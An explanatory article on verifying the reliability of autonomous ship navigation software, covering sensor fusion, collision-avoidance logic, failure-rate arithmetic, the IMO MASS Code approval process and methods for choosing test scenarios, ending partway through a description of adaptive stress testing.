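# Verifying the Reliability of a Shipboard AI: Why Extensive Testing Can Still Miss Failures

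## What a shipboard AI does and what it means for it to be reliable

On an autonomous ship, software does some or all of the bridge officers' work: keeping a lookout, judging whether another vessel is on a collision course, and changing course or speed in time. This software is the ship's autonomous navigation system. Verifying the system means gathering evidence that it will do this work safely in service. Most of that evidence has to come from simulators and from trials lasting weeks or months, but the ship may sail for decades.

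A few such ships already carry paying passengers and cargo. In Japan, the ferry Olympia Dream Seto has run between Okayama and the island of Shodoshima since December 2025. Genbu, a container ship about 134 metres long, began commercial service from Kobe to Tokyo on 30 January 2026, according to *World’s 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026) by The Nippon Foundation, the charity behind the Japanese programme. All four of the programme's ships had passed government inspection by late March, according to the foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026). The foundation rates them at "Level 4", a term borrowed from cars, meaning the ship can navigate without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions.

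The example here is an invented 90-metre coastal cargo vessel, slightly shorter than the smallest cargo ship in the Japanese programme. Its navigation system completed 10,000 simulated encounters and then 1,000 hours of sea trials without a failure. An encounter is a meeting with another vessel that requires a decision about collision risk. In service, the ship will sail 6,000 hours a year and meet 5,000 encounters, so the simulations equal two years of encounters and the sea trials equal two months of sailing. Designers rely more on simulation than on sea trials because, as the shipping company NYK (2026) points out, shipbuilders cannot easily test full-scale prototypes as carmakers do.

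This is a respectable record by industry standards. MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026) reports that the manufacturer Anschütz validated its collision-avoidance system in just over 250 collision scenarios and called the results excellent. Yet some time after the hypothetical ship enters service, it fails to give way to a small boat, and investigators will have to find the cause in its logs.

### The control loop

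The navigation system repeats the same cycle while the ship is under way. It measures the surroundings, works out what the other vessels are doing, decides whether to act, and sends commands to the rudder and engine.

The measurements come from several instruments with different weaknesses. Radar uses the echoes of radio pulses to measure the distance and direction of objects, even at night and in fog. Cameras help to show what kind of object is there, if visibility is good enough. Satellite positioning gives the ship's own position. The automatic identification system (AIS) is a radio transponder that broadcasts a vessel's identity, position, course and speed. It covers only vessels with a working transponder, and the data they broadcast may be wrong. The Olympia Dream Seto combines AIS, radar and other equipment to locate nearby ships, according to The Japan News' *Autonomous Passenger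 Ship Connects Mainland with Remote Island in Seto Inland Sea* (2026). The system also needs data on what its own ship is doing. Garofano, Pang and Negenborn (2025), in *Toward a structured framework for control performance and safety assessment*, describe research vessels with motion sensors and with encoders that count the turns of the propeller shaft.

The next step is fusion, in which the software works out which radar echo, camera shape and AIS message belong to the same vessel. It merges them into a track, a running estimate of the vessel's position, course and speed, and adjusts the estimate slightly with each new measurement. If the software matches the measurements wrongly, it can create two tracks for one boat or combine two boats into one track, and every later step then uses the wrong information.

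Prediction extends the tracks forward, in the simplest version by assuming that each vessel keeps its course and speed. Let **r** be the other vessel's position relative to one's own ship and **v** its relative velocity. The two vessels are closest after time t = −(**r**·**v**)/|**v**|², when they are |**r** + **v**t| apart.

Suppose the invented ship is steering north at 12 knots. A motorboat two nautical miles north and two nautical miles east of it is heading west at 10 knots. The formula gives a closest approach of 0.26 nautical miles, about 475 metres, in just under eleven minutes, with the ship crossing ahead of the boat.

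The collision regulations (COLREG) are the 1972 international rules on which vessel must give way and how. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its right-hand side must give way, which here means the ship. The rules do not set a distance that counts as too close. Expressions such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition, as the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes, and this makes the rules hard to turn into an algorithm. The manufacturer therefore has to pick a number. Suppose the invented ship's designers picked half a nautical mile. The predicted 0.26 nautical miles is less than that, so the ship must act.

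The software chooses a route by checking possible manoeuvres against predicted traffic, water depth and the collision regulations. In this example, a 40-degree turn to the right would increase the closest approach to 0.85 nautical miles and take the ship behind the boat. A control algorithm then converts the chosen heading and speed into rudder angles and engine settings. A loaded cargo ship responds slowly, and the boat may turn too, so the first decision is always subject to change. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review, notes that updated observations let the system reassess the encounter during the manoeuvre.

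### Learned parts and written parts

"AI" is a loose name for this system, since engineers write much of it by hand. They use ordinary code to calculate the closest approach, and typically also to decode AIS messages, maintain the tracks with filters and steer the ship. Camera recognition is the part most likely to be learned from data. Nobody can write down what a fishing boat looks like from every angle in every light, so developers train a neural network on labelled images until it classifies them well.

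A collision-avoidance system can follow written rules or learn its own policy, and *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) draws on literature that includes both kinds. In model predictive control, the software simulates the ship's motion a few minutes ahead under various commands and picks the command that scores best on a written formula. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, using a score for each outcome. Some systems combine the two approaches. For example, a designer may write the rule that other vessels must stay outside a safety zone around the ship, and fit the shape of the zone to traffic data.

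This difference affects how the system can be verified. An inspector can read a written rule, find the half-mile threshold and challenge it, but a trained network's "rule" is held in a very large number of fitted values that can't be read that way. The evidence about the network therefore comes mostly from observing what it does. The written rules also need careful checking, because a wrong number can go unnoticed for years even when it is there to be read. The buyer may not know which parts of the system are learned. For example, the Nippon Foundation's announcements of its four ships do not identify the learned components.

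### The people who watch

People still supervise the AI. On the Olympia Dream Seto's demonstration run in December 2025, the captain watched the route and surrounding traffic on a monitor and touched no controls, but the crew stays aboard for emergencies and a centre ashore monitors the equipment. Norway is moving more of the supervision ashore. In February 2026, one technician ashore began overseeing three vessels at once in a trial, with bridge teams still aboard, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. One of the three, the Marit, was built to cross the Oslofjord with nobody on board. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* reports that it still carried two people in July 2026 while it awaited final approval.

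A human supervisor may add less safety than one would hope. According to MarineLink's summary of its 2025 annual report, Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch concluded that humans make poor monitors and that under-stimulated watchkeepers find other things to do. Supervisors who do step in also make the accident record harder to interpret, because they prevent accidents that would have exposed the system's mistakes.

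### Failure, fault and reliability

A failure is therefore any event in which the system does not do what safe operation requires, whether or not an accident follows. If the invented ship holds its course towards the motorboat and the officer on watch takes the controls with a minute to spare, the navigation system has still failed.

A fault is a defect or condition that can cause a failure. It may be in the software, hardware, data or requirements, and it can remain there indefinitely without causing a failure. For example, a wrong depth on the electronic chart is a fault from the day someone enters it, but it causes a failure only when the ship relies on that depth.

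IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, the non-mandatory code that the UN's shipping agency adopted in 2026, defines failure slightly more narrowly, as an item's loss of the ability to perform its specified function. Under this definition, a system that keeps to a dangerously small safe distance has arguably not failed, because it did what was specified. The broader sense is the useful one for judging whether a ship is safe.

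Reliability is the probability that the system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as an hour of sailing or an encounter. Suppose the invented ship's system fails in one encounter in 10,000. With 5,000 encounters a year, the failure rate is 0.5 a year, or one per 12,000 hours of sailing. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate λ, the reliability over a time t is e^(−λt). Over one year this is e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent, so a system that handles 99.99 percent of its encounters correctly has about a 39 percent chance of failing at least once in its first year.

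Some published percentages can be mistaken for measures of reliability. The Ocean Newsletter reported that in a 2022 Japanese trial the "autonomous navigation ratio", the share of the voyage that the system navigated by itself, was 97.4 percent on the way out and 99.7 percent on the way back. The other 2.6 percent of the outbound voyage may include moments when a cautious crew took over from a system that was doing nothing wrong, and the 97.4 percent may include a pass that was much too close. Converting either figure into a failure rate would require a record of what happened in each encounter.

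### Random and systematic failure

Engineers learned to calculate reliability on hardware, and hardware has a convenient property: it breaks at random times. Bearings wear and salt water creeps into connectors. No one can predict when a particular radar will stop, but a manufacturer with thousands of sets at sea can count the failures, work out a rate and advise owners to replace a part before it wears out. A second radar helps enormously. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a voyage, and the breakdowns are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. (Independence is a real condition here. Two radars on one power supply can go dark together.)

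Software fails when the ship meets conditions that trigger a fault already in the program, not because it wears out. This is a systematic failure, and it recurs whenever those conditions do. Restarting the computer may clear the immediate trouble but does not remove the fault. A second computer running the same program on the same inputs produces the same wrong answer, so the one-in-a-million figure for the twin radars does not apply here. Independently written software helps more, though two teams working from the same mistaken requirement may well make the same mistake. Every sister ship with that version of the software also carries the fault.

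The errors of learned components are also deterministic, even if they look random. Once training has fixed the network's parameters, the same image yields the same classification. If the network recognises a boat in one frame and misses it in the next, it has responded to some difference between the frames, however slight.

IMO defines systematic failure by its origin, as the consequence of inadequate work processes. This fits reasonably well with defining it by recurrence, because poor design work leaves faults that later recur. These failures are hard to measure because they recur.

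### How a deterministic program can have a failure probability

If a program always does the same thing in the same situation, then in any given situation it either fails or it doesn't. Where, then, does the "one in 10,000" probability of failure come from?

The program's reliability is a probability because we don't know in advance which situations the ship will meet at sea, even though the program's response to each one is fixed. Let P(s) be the probability that an encounter in service presents situation s, and let f(s) be 1 if the program fails in that situation and 0 if it succeeds. The probability of failure per encounter is then the sum of P(s) × f(s) over all situations.

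"Situation" here must include the traffic and weather, the state of the ship's own sensors, whatever the software has stored from the previous minutes, and the order in which sensor messages reach the computer. That order can differ between two otherwise identical encounters if the messages' timing shifts by milliseconds, which is one reason real systems do not always repeat themselves exactly.

A ship's operational profile lists the situations it will meet and how often each occurs. The probability of failure depends on both the program and this profile. Suppose a fault in the invented ship's software causes a failure only when three particular circumstances coincide. On one route they coincide in one encounter out of 50,000, and on another in one out of 2,000. Over 5,000 encounters a year, the owner should expect 0.1 failures on the first route and 2.5 on the second from the same software.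 A reliability figure is therefore close to meaningless without its operating conditions. So is a test record, because simulated encounters sample only the mix of situations the testers put into the simulator. If the three circumstances never coincide there, even ten million tests will not reveal the fault.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification. Validation means checking whether the specification is right, that is, whether a system that met it perfectly would be safe in the waters where the ship will sail. IMO defines validation slightly differently, to include compliance with technical requirements as well as proof of safety in real-world operation. The definitions above keep these two issues separate.

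The half-mile rule shows why they need to be kept apart. If the specification requires the invented ship to pass every vessel at half a nautical mile or more, a simulator can check this ten thousand times and find no violations. This is verification, and it is useful, but it doesn't show whether half a mile is a sensible distance in a narrow channel, where there may not be that much room, or whether real motorboats hold their course as reliably as simulated ones. Sea trials can partly answer these questions, because real traffic isn't designed to match the specification. But at the rate expected in service, 1,000 hours of trials would include only about 830 encounters.

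When the invented ship fails to give way to the small boat, its software may have departed from the specification, or it may have followed a specification that was wrong. More simulated encounters could expose a departure from the specification if they included the right conditions. They would be much less likely to expose an error in the specification itself, because the simulator's standard for a correct manoeuvre comes from the same specification.

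## Stating what the system must do, where, and how reliably

If a manufacturer promises only that a ship "navigates safely and complies with the collision regulations", no test can prove the promise false, because people can always argue about what "safely" means. A testable claim specifies a function, the conditions in which it holds, what counts as a failure, how often failures may occur and how much confidence the evidence must give. For the invented ship, it might read:

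> The navigation system will detect every vessel longer than five metres, pass at least half a nautical mile from it and obey the collision regulations. It will do this on the coastal part of the route, outside port approaches, when visibility is at least two nautical miles, waves are no higher than 2.5 metres, no more than 12 vessels are within six nautical miles and at least one radar is working. An encounter under these conditions is a failure if the system does not do all of this or if a person takes over to prevent a violation. No more than one in 10,000 encounters will be a failure, given the mix of encounters typical of this route. The tests must support this with 95 percent confidence.

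A simulated crossing in these conditions that ends with the vessels 0.3 nautical miles apart is now a failure, and enough such crossings refute the claim. At a 95 percent confidence level, a system whose true failure rate exceeds the limit has at most a one in 20 chance of passing the tests by luck.

### Envelope, design domain and fallback

The MASS Code provides terms for describing the conditions. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) contains the full text. The applicant for approval writes the basic document, the concept of operations, which describes the ship, its autonomous functions and the division of work between people and software. The flag state, the country that registers the ship, judges every later step against this document.

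The concept of operations includes the operational envelope, the set of conditions in which the ship as a whole can operate safely, including all reasonably foreseeable degraded states. An operational design domain is the equivalent for a single system. On the invented ship, the camera's design domain might be daylight with two miles of visibility. At dusk the camera is outside its domain, but the ship can still navigate by radar and AIS, so the ship is in a degraded state within its envelope.

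If both radars then fail, the ship leaves its envelope and should enter a fallback state, a safe condition the designers chose in advance. It might slow to four knots and call the officer to the controls. A stationary cargo ship in a channel is a hazard to others, so stopping is not always safe. IMO therefore asks designers to assess the risk of each fallback state and to make the procedure for entering and leaving it testable. IMO calls a ship's state unsafe if the ship is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state.

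The Code uses these terms somewhat inconsistently. Its system design chapter uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps working at reduced performance after a failure, which would be a degraded state under chapter 8. A verifier should check which meaning a manufacturer intends.

### The approval steps and the test plan

IMO divides approval into five steps, which may overlap:

1. **Preliminary design development.** The applicant submits the concept of operations, a high-level risk assessment and a draft of the requirements that the ship will have to meet.
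2. **Preliminary design approval.** The applicant adds a fuller risk assessment, a list of which tasks fall to people and which to software, and a verification and validation plan.
3. **Testing, simulation and other verification and validation.** The applicant carries out the plan and reports the results.
4. **Final approval.** The applicant shows that the tests have demonstrated every requirement.
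5. **Operation.** Changes to the ship or its use can reopen the risk assessment. IMO's example is a shore control centre with approval to operate one ship that takes on a second.

The plan should consider eight matters. The tests and arrangements in the right-hand column are invented.

| Matter in IMO's list | Example on the invented ship |
|---|---|
| High-risk functions and components | More tests of give-way decisions than of voyage planning |
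| Boundary conditions, safety requirements and constraints | Encounters with 12 vessels nearby, then with 13 |
| Cybersecurity features protecting safety-critical components | A forged AIS message reporting a ship that does not exist |
| Incorrect and unexpected inputs, input sequences and timing | A position report that arrives 30 seconds late, after a newer one |
| Reaction to faults and failures | One radar losing power in the middle of a turn |
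| Fail-safe modes and fallback states | Both radars failing in traffic |
| Operational procedures for the tests | A rule on who may stop a sea trial |
| No additional hazards from the tests | A safety boat standing by when a trial uses a real motorboat |

Timing errors are easy to overlook because every message may be correct in itself. A motorboat at 10 knots covers 154 metres in 30 seconds. If the software treats a 30-second-old position report as current, it places the boat that far from its radar echo and may create a second track. A simulator that delivers every message promptly and in order will never reproduce this error, so testers have to vary the messages' delays and order as well as their contents.

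IMO adds that simulation should not replace full-scale testing. But IMO sets no minimum number of tests, failure rate or confidence level, so a plan could cover all eight matters and still provide little information about reliability.

The non-mandatory Code took effect on 1 July 2026 for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). It therefore does not cover passenger ferries such as the Olympia Dream Seto. According to IMO's report of the session, IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version in 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, but several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036.

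Before then, governments are supposed to collect evidence on how the Code works, in what IMO calls an experience-building phase. The committee ran out of time in May to design this phase and left it to its next session, which runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). In early December, governments therefore still had no agreed framework for collecting the evidence.

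### Choosing the number

IMO asks for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but gives no figure. The applicant and the flag state have to agree on how to judge it.

They could start from accident statistics. Worldwide, vessels over 100 gross tonnage had 2,818 reported incidents in 2025, according to figures from the insurer Allianz Commercial in Maritime Professional (2026). To turn this count into a rate, they would have to divide it by hours sailed or by the number of encounters. More than half of the incidents (1,505) were machinery damage or failure, so a target based on the total would set the navigation system's allowed incident rate too high.

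Suppose the flag state's records show 25 collisions in ten years among 500 coastal ships similar to the invented one. At 5,000 encounters per ship per year, this is one collision per million encounters. But the claim limits failures, and most failures don't end in a collision, because the other vessel moves away or there happens to be enough room. If one failure in 100 ends in a collision, the equivalent limit is one failure in 10,000 encounters, as in the claim. If one in ten does, the limit is one in 100,000. The target depends heavily on this ratio, which is hard to establish because near misses leave no casualty reports.

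The alternative is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronic systems. IMO lists it in two footnotes but does not adopt its figures. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions in frequent or continuous use, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average interval at 6,000 hours a year |
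|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 17 to 170 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 170 to 1,700 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,700 to 17,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 17,000 to 170,000 years |

Engineers choose a safety integrity level (SIL) based on how severe the harm could be, how often people face the danger and whether they could escape it. The invented ship's limit of one failure in 10,000 encounters equals about 8 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, eight times the maximum for SIL 1, the least strict level. Its collisions alone, at about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, would meet SIL 2. Anyone who quotes a level for a ship therefore needs to specify which events they are counting.

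Many suppliers of industrial control equipment already know the bands, which provide a numerical target before any autonomous ship has sailed. But the bands don't come from a comparison with crewed ships, and the standard's failure calculations deal with random hardware failures. For software, the standard prescribes development methods instead, so a buyer of "SIL 2" software learns how carefully the developers were supposed to work, but not how often the program fails. Accident statistics are the better basis for the overall target because they address the comparison IMO asks for. The bands are more useful for hardware such as steering actuators and power supplies.

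Engineers can also compare two designs directly. In *A Stochastic Approach for Evaluating the Reliability of a MASS*, Corsi, Jakovlev and colleagues (2026) calculated the probability that a search and rescue patrol vessel would complete its mission with and without a crew. They would accept the uncrewed design if it was at least as likely to complete the mission, and it was when uncertainty about component lifetimes was moderate. Greater uncertainty made the two designs harder to tell apart. The method assumes a constant failure rate for each component, which suits machinery better than software whose failures depend on the situation.

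### The operational profile

A limit of one failure in 10,000 encounters means little without an operational profile, a concept that goes back to John Musa of AT&T Bell Labs. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) recommended using the profile to focus development and testing on the functions that people use most. Those functions will then have had the most attention if a deadline cuts testing short. To measure reliability, testers choose cases at random according to expected use (Briand, 2010).

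For a ship, much of the profile can come from recorded AIS messages. An analyst takes a year of messages from the route, reconstructs the vessels' tracks and picks out coastal ships similar to the invented one. The analyst then uses the closest-approach formula to find every case in which one of these ships was on course to pass within, say, one nautical mile of another vessel, sorts the cases into head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, and adds the weather at the time. The predicted distance works better than the actual one because a good officer turns early, which makes a risky encounter look like a comfortable pass.

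Suppose 1,400 of the invented ship's 5,000 annual encounters are crossings in which it must give way, and waves exceed two metres for 10 percent of the year. Taking 10 percent of 1,400 gives an estimate of 140 such crossings in rough water, but the real number may be much lower because small boats tend to stay in harbour in bad weather. The analyst should therefore count give-way crossings in rough water directly.

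AIS data also omit many motorboats and small fishing boats, because IMO requires the equipment only on passenger ships, other ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, and cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on domestic voyages. This gap is serious because the boat that the invented ship fails to avoid may well be one of those missing. Radar or camera surveys from the shore can fill part of the gap. The profile also needs the state of the ship's own sensors, which has to come from maintenance records.

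### Splitting the claim into contracts

The claim covers the whole navigation system, but different companies may supply its radar, tracking software and autopilot. Each company needs to know what its own part must achieve. An assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it, can divide the claim into smaller ones.

*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues, 2024) does this for a passenger ferry. It gives each component a "contract", which states a guarantee about the component's behaviour and the assumptions the guarantee depends on. The guarantee for the ferry as a whole is that it keeps a safe minimum distance from obstacles, which it does by changing speed along a fixed crossing path. The motion planner, the software that issues the movement commands, inherits this guarantee.

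The researchers then asked how the planner could cause a collision. It might issue no command, or order the wrong speed, position or heading. Tracing the possible causes gave them four assumptions, each of which someone or something else has to guarantee:

| The planner assumes that | Who or what guarantees it |
|---|---|
| It has a valid route and safe minimum distance | The person or system responsible for configuring the ferry |
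| It receives accurate data on all obstacles | The situational awareness system |
| It receives accurate data on the ferry itself | The situational awareness system |
| The ferry moves accurately as ordered | The positioning system |

Assessors can then check that no component assumes more than another guarantees. "Accurately" here means within an agreed minimum accuracy, but the published contracts include no figures for it. Glomsrud and colleagues note that a guarantee has to be exact and quantitative before anyone can test it.

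On the invented ship, the required distance is half a nautical mile, or 926 metres. Suppose the tracking software guarantees another vessel's position to within 50 metres and its velocity to within 0.2 metres per second, and the autopilot guarantees to keep within 40 metres of the planned track. If the closest approach is eleven minutes away, the velocity error could add 132 metres to the position error. The planner must therefore aim for 926 + 50 + 132 + 40 = 1,148 metres, or about 0.62 nautical miles.

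Now suppose heavy rain increases the velocity error to 0.5 metres per second. This could add 330 metres instead of 132, and the ship might pass only 728 metres from the other vessel even though the planner and autopilot met their guarantees. Investigators would know from the contracts to examine the tracking software.

Some assumptions are not guaranteed by any component. The ferry's situational awareness system assumes that obstacles have certain properties and behave in certain ways, but no contract requires boat owners to meet those assumptions. The invented ship's designers might similarly assume that no boat exceeds 40 knots. They should write this assumption into the envelope and check it against real traffic.

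### Vague envelopes and narrow definitions of failure

If the invented ship's envelope had specified only "good visibility and moderate traffic", testers would not have known which scenarios to include. After the ship failed to give way to the small boat, the manufacturer could have argued that traffic that day was not moderate. IMO's template for the concept of operations suggests a better form, a limit of "X" ships within six nautical miles. IMO also expects each autonomous system to detect whether it is within its design domain, so the limits should be worded so that a programmer can write a test for them, which is possible for "more than 12 vessels" but not for "moderate traffic".

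Even with precise limits, a manufacturer could reduce the failure rate by narrowing the envelope until the ship hands over to the officer whenever traffic becomes difficult. The claim should therefore also limit how often the ship may leave its envelope.

Counting only collisions as failures leaves out many other dangerous events, though it has the advantage that people rarely dispute whether two ships have hit each other. Britain's figures for 2025 include 67 collisions, 81 losses of control and 64 contacts, in which a ship hits something other than another vessel, such as a quay, according to the Nautilus Federation's *MAIB 2025 data shows persistent risk of accidents*.

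Counting only collisions would also make the sea trials almost useless as evidence. Suppose the invented ship's system fails ten times as often as the claim allows, and one failure in 100 ends in a collision. The ship would still have a 99 percent chance of completing the roughly 830 encounters in its trials without a collision. An alert officer would make a collision even less likely.

A broader definition takes more work to write. For example, IMO asks for "timely" decisions to change course or speed, and someone has to turn this into a number, such as starting the turn at least six minutes before the closest approach. In some encounters, a motorboat will suddenly turn towards the ship and no manoeuvre could keep them half a mile apart. Testers can reasonably exclude these encounters, as long as they write down the exclusion before seeing the results.

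## Choosing and running the test scenarios

A scenario specifies the traffic, the weather, the waters and the state of the ship's own equipment for one test. The claim for the invented ship covers far more scenarios than anyone could run, so testers have to choose. Until recently, researchers chose very few. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 132 papers published since 2010 that proposed navigation algorithms for ships. Developers tested 86 of the algorithms in simulation, with between 1 and 12 scenarios each, often designed by hand. They tested three with a real or model boat and did not verify or validate the other 43 at all. In 82 percent of the papers, the ship had only one other vessel to deal with.

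Manufacturers now run hundreds or thousands of scenarios, but nobody has settled how many are enough. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe et al., 2025) orders the scenarios by frequency, from situations that a ship will meet within months to those it may meet once in 100 years. Testers work towards the rarer situations, fixing failures as they go, until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. How far they get depends on how they choose the scenarios as well as how many they run.

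### Standard encounters

The best-known standard set of test scenarios is the 22 Imazu encounters, in which one to three other ships are on course to collide with the ship under test unless someone acts. Because many researchers use them, they allow fair comparisons between systems. But they specify only the positions and courses of the ships, so a system can pass all 22 without being tested in rain or with a failed radar. Developers also know the set in advance and can tune their software to it.

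Testers can add some of the missing conditions. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), at Texas A&M University and the American Bureau of Shipping, did this in *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation*. They placed an Imazu encounter in a simulated Port of Los Angeles and repeated it in different weather and with different radars. In this encounter, one ship crosses from the right of the ship being tested while another approaches it head-on. All three are 175-metre container ships travelling at about 19 knots.

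| Weather | Radar | Closest approach to crossing ship | Closest approach to head-on ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Nominal, 10 kW | 606 m | 701 m |
| Moderate | Nominal, 10 kW | 607 m | 784 m |
| Severe | Nominal, 10 kW | 610 m | 1,137 m |
| Severe | High-power, 25 kW | 606 m | 771 m |
| Severe | Low-power, 7 kW | 605 m | 1,089 m |

The ship passed the other ships at a greater distance in severe weather (fog, 1.5-metre waves and 100 millimetres of rain an hour) than in ideal weather, but it was reacting to bad data. A tester who looked only at the closest approach would wrongly conclude that the system had performed better. The error in the other ships' positions had grown from about 0.1 metres to 60 metres, and the error in their velocity from 0.02 to 15 metres per second, more than the ships' actual speed. The collision alarm went off four times in ten seconds while the other ships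 were still outside the zone in which it should have acted. The ship therefore turned too early and by up to 55 degrees, compared with 31.5 degrees in ideal weather. Patil and colleagues warn that such unnecessary turns could be dangerous in heavy traffic. With the high-power radar, the passing distance fell most of the way back to its fair-weather value, which suggests that the radar errors rather than the waves caused most of the change.

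The simulator also contains the port's charted depths, and the navigation software treats water that is too shallow for the ship as an obstacle. But the published comparisons vary only the weather and the radar, so they provide little evidence of how confined waters affect the system.

### Recorded traffic

Testers can also base scenarios on real ship traffic. The Dutch research institute MARIN reports in *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (2026) that it chose scenarios from AIS data for two sea areas, with advice from experienced seafarers. It then scored two collision-avoidance systems on safety, compliance with the collision regulations and operational performance.

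Suppose the hypothetical ship's testers draw their 10,000 encounters at random from a year of AIS tracks on its route. Common situations then appear about as often as they will in service, so the testers can use the results to estimate the failure rate. The sample also includes combinations that nobody would have thought to design, such as a ferry leaving port just as the fishing fleet returns.

A sample of encounters can easily miss rare situations. If the circumstances that trigger a fault coincide in one encounter out of 50,000, a sample of 10,000 will contain 0.2 such encounters on average. The chance of drawing at least one is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 percent. That chance falls to zero if the fault involves one of the small boats missing from AIS data.

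Recorded vessels also can't react to the system under test. In the recording, a fishing boat may have held its course because a cargo ship turned away early enough. If the navigation system steers the cargo ship in the test and turns two minutes later, the boat still holds its course, although a real skipper might have become alarmed and turned. Testers can program the boat to respond, but then the result depends on their model of how skippers behave.

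### From hazards to test cases

Hazard analysis starts from what could go wrong, even if no one has recorded it happening. In *Safety Assessment of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Hake, Austel and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center worked through an example in which an ordinary situation, another vessel overtaking a 40-metre autonomous ship, leads to a larger risk.

The analysts list the ship's basic actions and apply keywords such as "no", "less" and "too early" to each. For example, applying "less" to "change course" gives a turn too small to avoid the overtaking vessel. They then apply the keywords to the ship's components. Applying "less" to the rudder gives too little deflection, which could cause that small turn. Finally, they draw a fault tree, a diagram of the events that have to coincide to produce the accident. It includes conditions at sea as well as defects on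 board.

In this example, one chain of causes starts with a current from astern. A rudder works by deflecting the water that flows past it. If the ship is making 5 knots over the ground with a 2-knot current behind it, the water passes the hull at only 3 knots. The force on a rudder grows roughly with the square of the flow speed, so, leaving aside the wash from the propeller, the rudder has about 36 percent of the force it would have in still water. Software that ignores the current will plan a turn the ship can't make.

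Hake and colleagues turned this chain into a formal test case. The overtaking vessel approaches at 10 knots and is on course to hit the ship in six minutes. It begins to turn away, but not enough. The test case does not specify the exact tracks, so a solver, a program that finds values satisfying mathematical constraints, generates as many versions as the testers want. The testers then delete the ship's planned track from each version and let the navigation system steer.

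To pass, the ship must at first hold its course and speed, as the collision regulations require of a vessel being overtaken. When the two vessels are between 500 and 400 metres apart, the ship may start turning right. Before the gap falls below 200 metres, the ship must be at least 100 metres to the side of the other vessel's projected course and stay there until the other vessel has passed. In one demonstration, the ship moved clear but returned to its route too early. A monitoring program reported the failure as soon as the ship could no longer meet the conditions, so the testers could have stopped the run then.

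These distances are expert judgements for one kind of ship, because the collision regulations give no figures. Vasanthan and colleagues therefore want experienced people to spot-check the automatic verdicts and investigate odd results.

Hazard analysis can produce a rare but dangerous scenario that 10,000 random draws would probably miss. Its main limitation is that analysts have to think of the hazard. They can trace a current's effect on the rudder because they understand how both work, but they can't work out in the same way which pattern of light on the water will make a neural network overlook a boat.

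### Combinations of factors

A more mechanical approach is to list the factors that might matter and combine them. Suppose the invented ship's testers choose ten factors, each with four levels. Rain can be absent, light, moderate or heavy. The other vessel's AIS can be working, delayed, wrong or absent. The ship may have both radars, only the first, only the second, or one that fails during the encounter. The other seven factors might include the type of encounter, the other vessel's speed and wave height.

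Ten factors with four levels each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. If each takes a minute to simulate, one computer needs two years and 100 computers need about a week, so a manufacturer could run them all. But a second vessel with four factors of its own multiplies the number by 256, and the 100 computers would then need five years. Four levels are also coarse, so tests with waves of one metre and two metres may miss a problem that occurs only at one and a half.

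Testing only pairs of factors takes far fewer tests. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 720. Each test covers 45 of these combinations, so perhaps 30 well-chosen tests can cover them all. These tests will expose a fault that always appears when, say, the first radar is off and the other vessel's AIS is delayed.

Suppose a fault occurs only with moderate rain, a boat without AIS and only the first radar working. Ten factors form 120 sets of three, each with 64 combinations, for a total of 7,680. Each test covers one combination from each set, so thirty tests cover at most 3,600 and will more likely than not miss this fault. Covering every combination of three factors takes at least 64 tests, and in practice somewhat more. A simulator can easily run that many, so testers have little reason to stop at pairs unless each test needs a real ship.

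Testing combinations of listed factors doesn't help find failures caused by a factor nobody listed. The proportion of tests that fail isn't the failure rate in service, because the tests give rare combinations as much weight as common ones.

### Searching for failures

In adaptive stress testing, a program uses the result of each simulated run to look for a worse one. Researchers first applied the method to aircraft collision avoidance. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, set it out formally, and in its basic form it works like this:

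1. The simulation is in some state *s*, which includes the position, course and speed of every vessel and whatever the navigation system has stored.
2. The search program chooses a disturbance *x*, such as a new course for a motorboat or an error in a radar reading. A probability model gives the likelihood of that disturbance in that state, p(x | s).
3. The simulator moves forward one step, and the navigation system responds.
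4. The search program receives a reward of log p(x | s). This is close to zero for a likely disturbance and strongly negative for an unlikely one.
5. If the run ends in a failure, the program receives a fixed reward R. If it ends without one, the program loses d, the distance by which the ship missed a failure.
6. The program adjusts its choices to increase its total reward and starts again.

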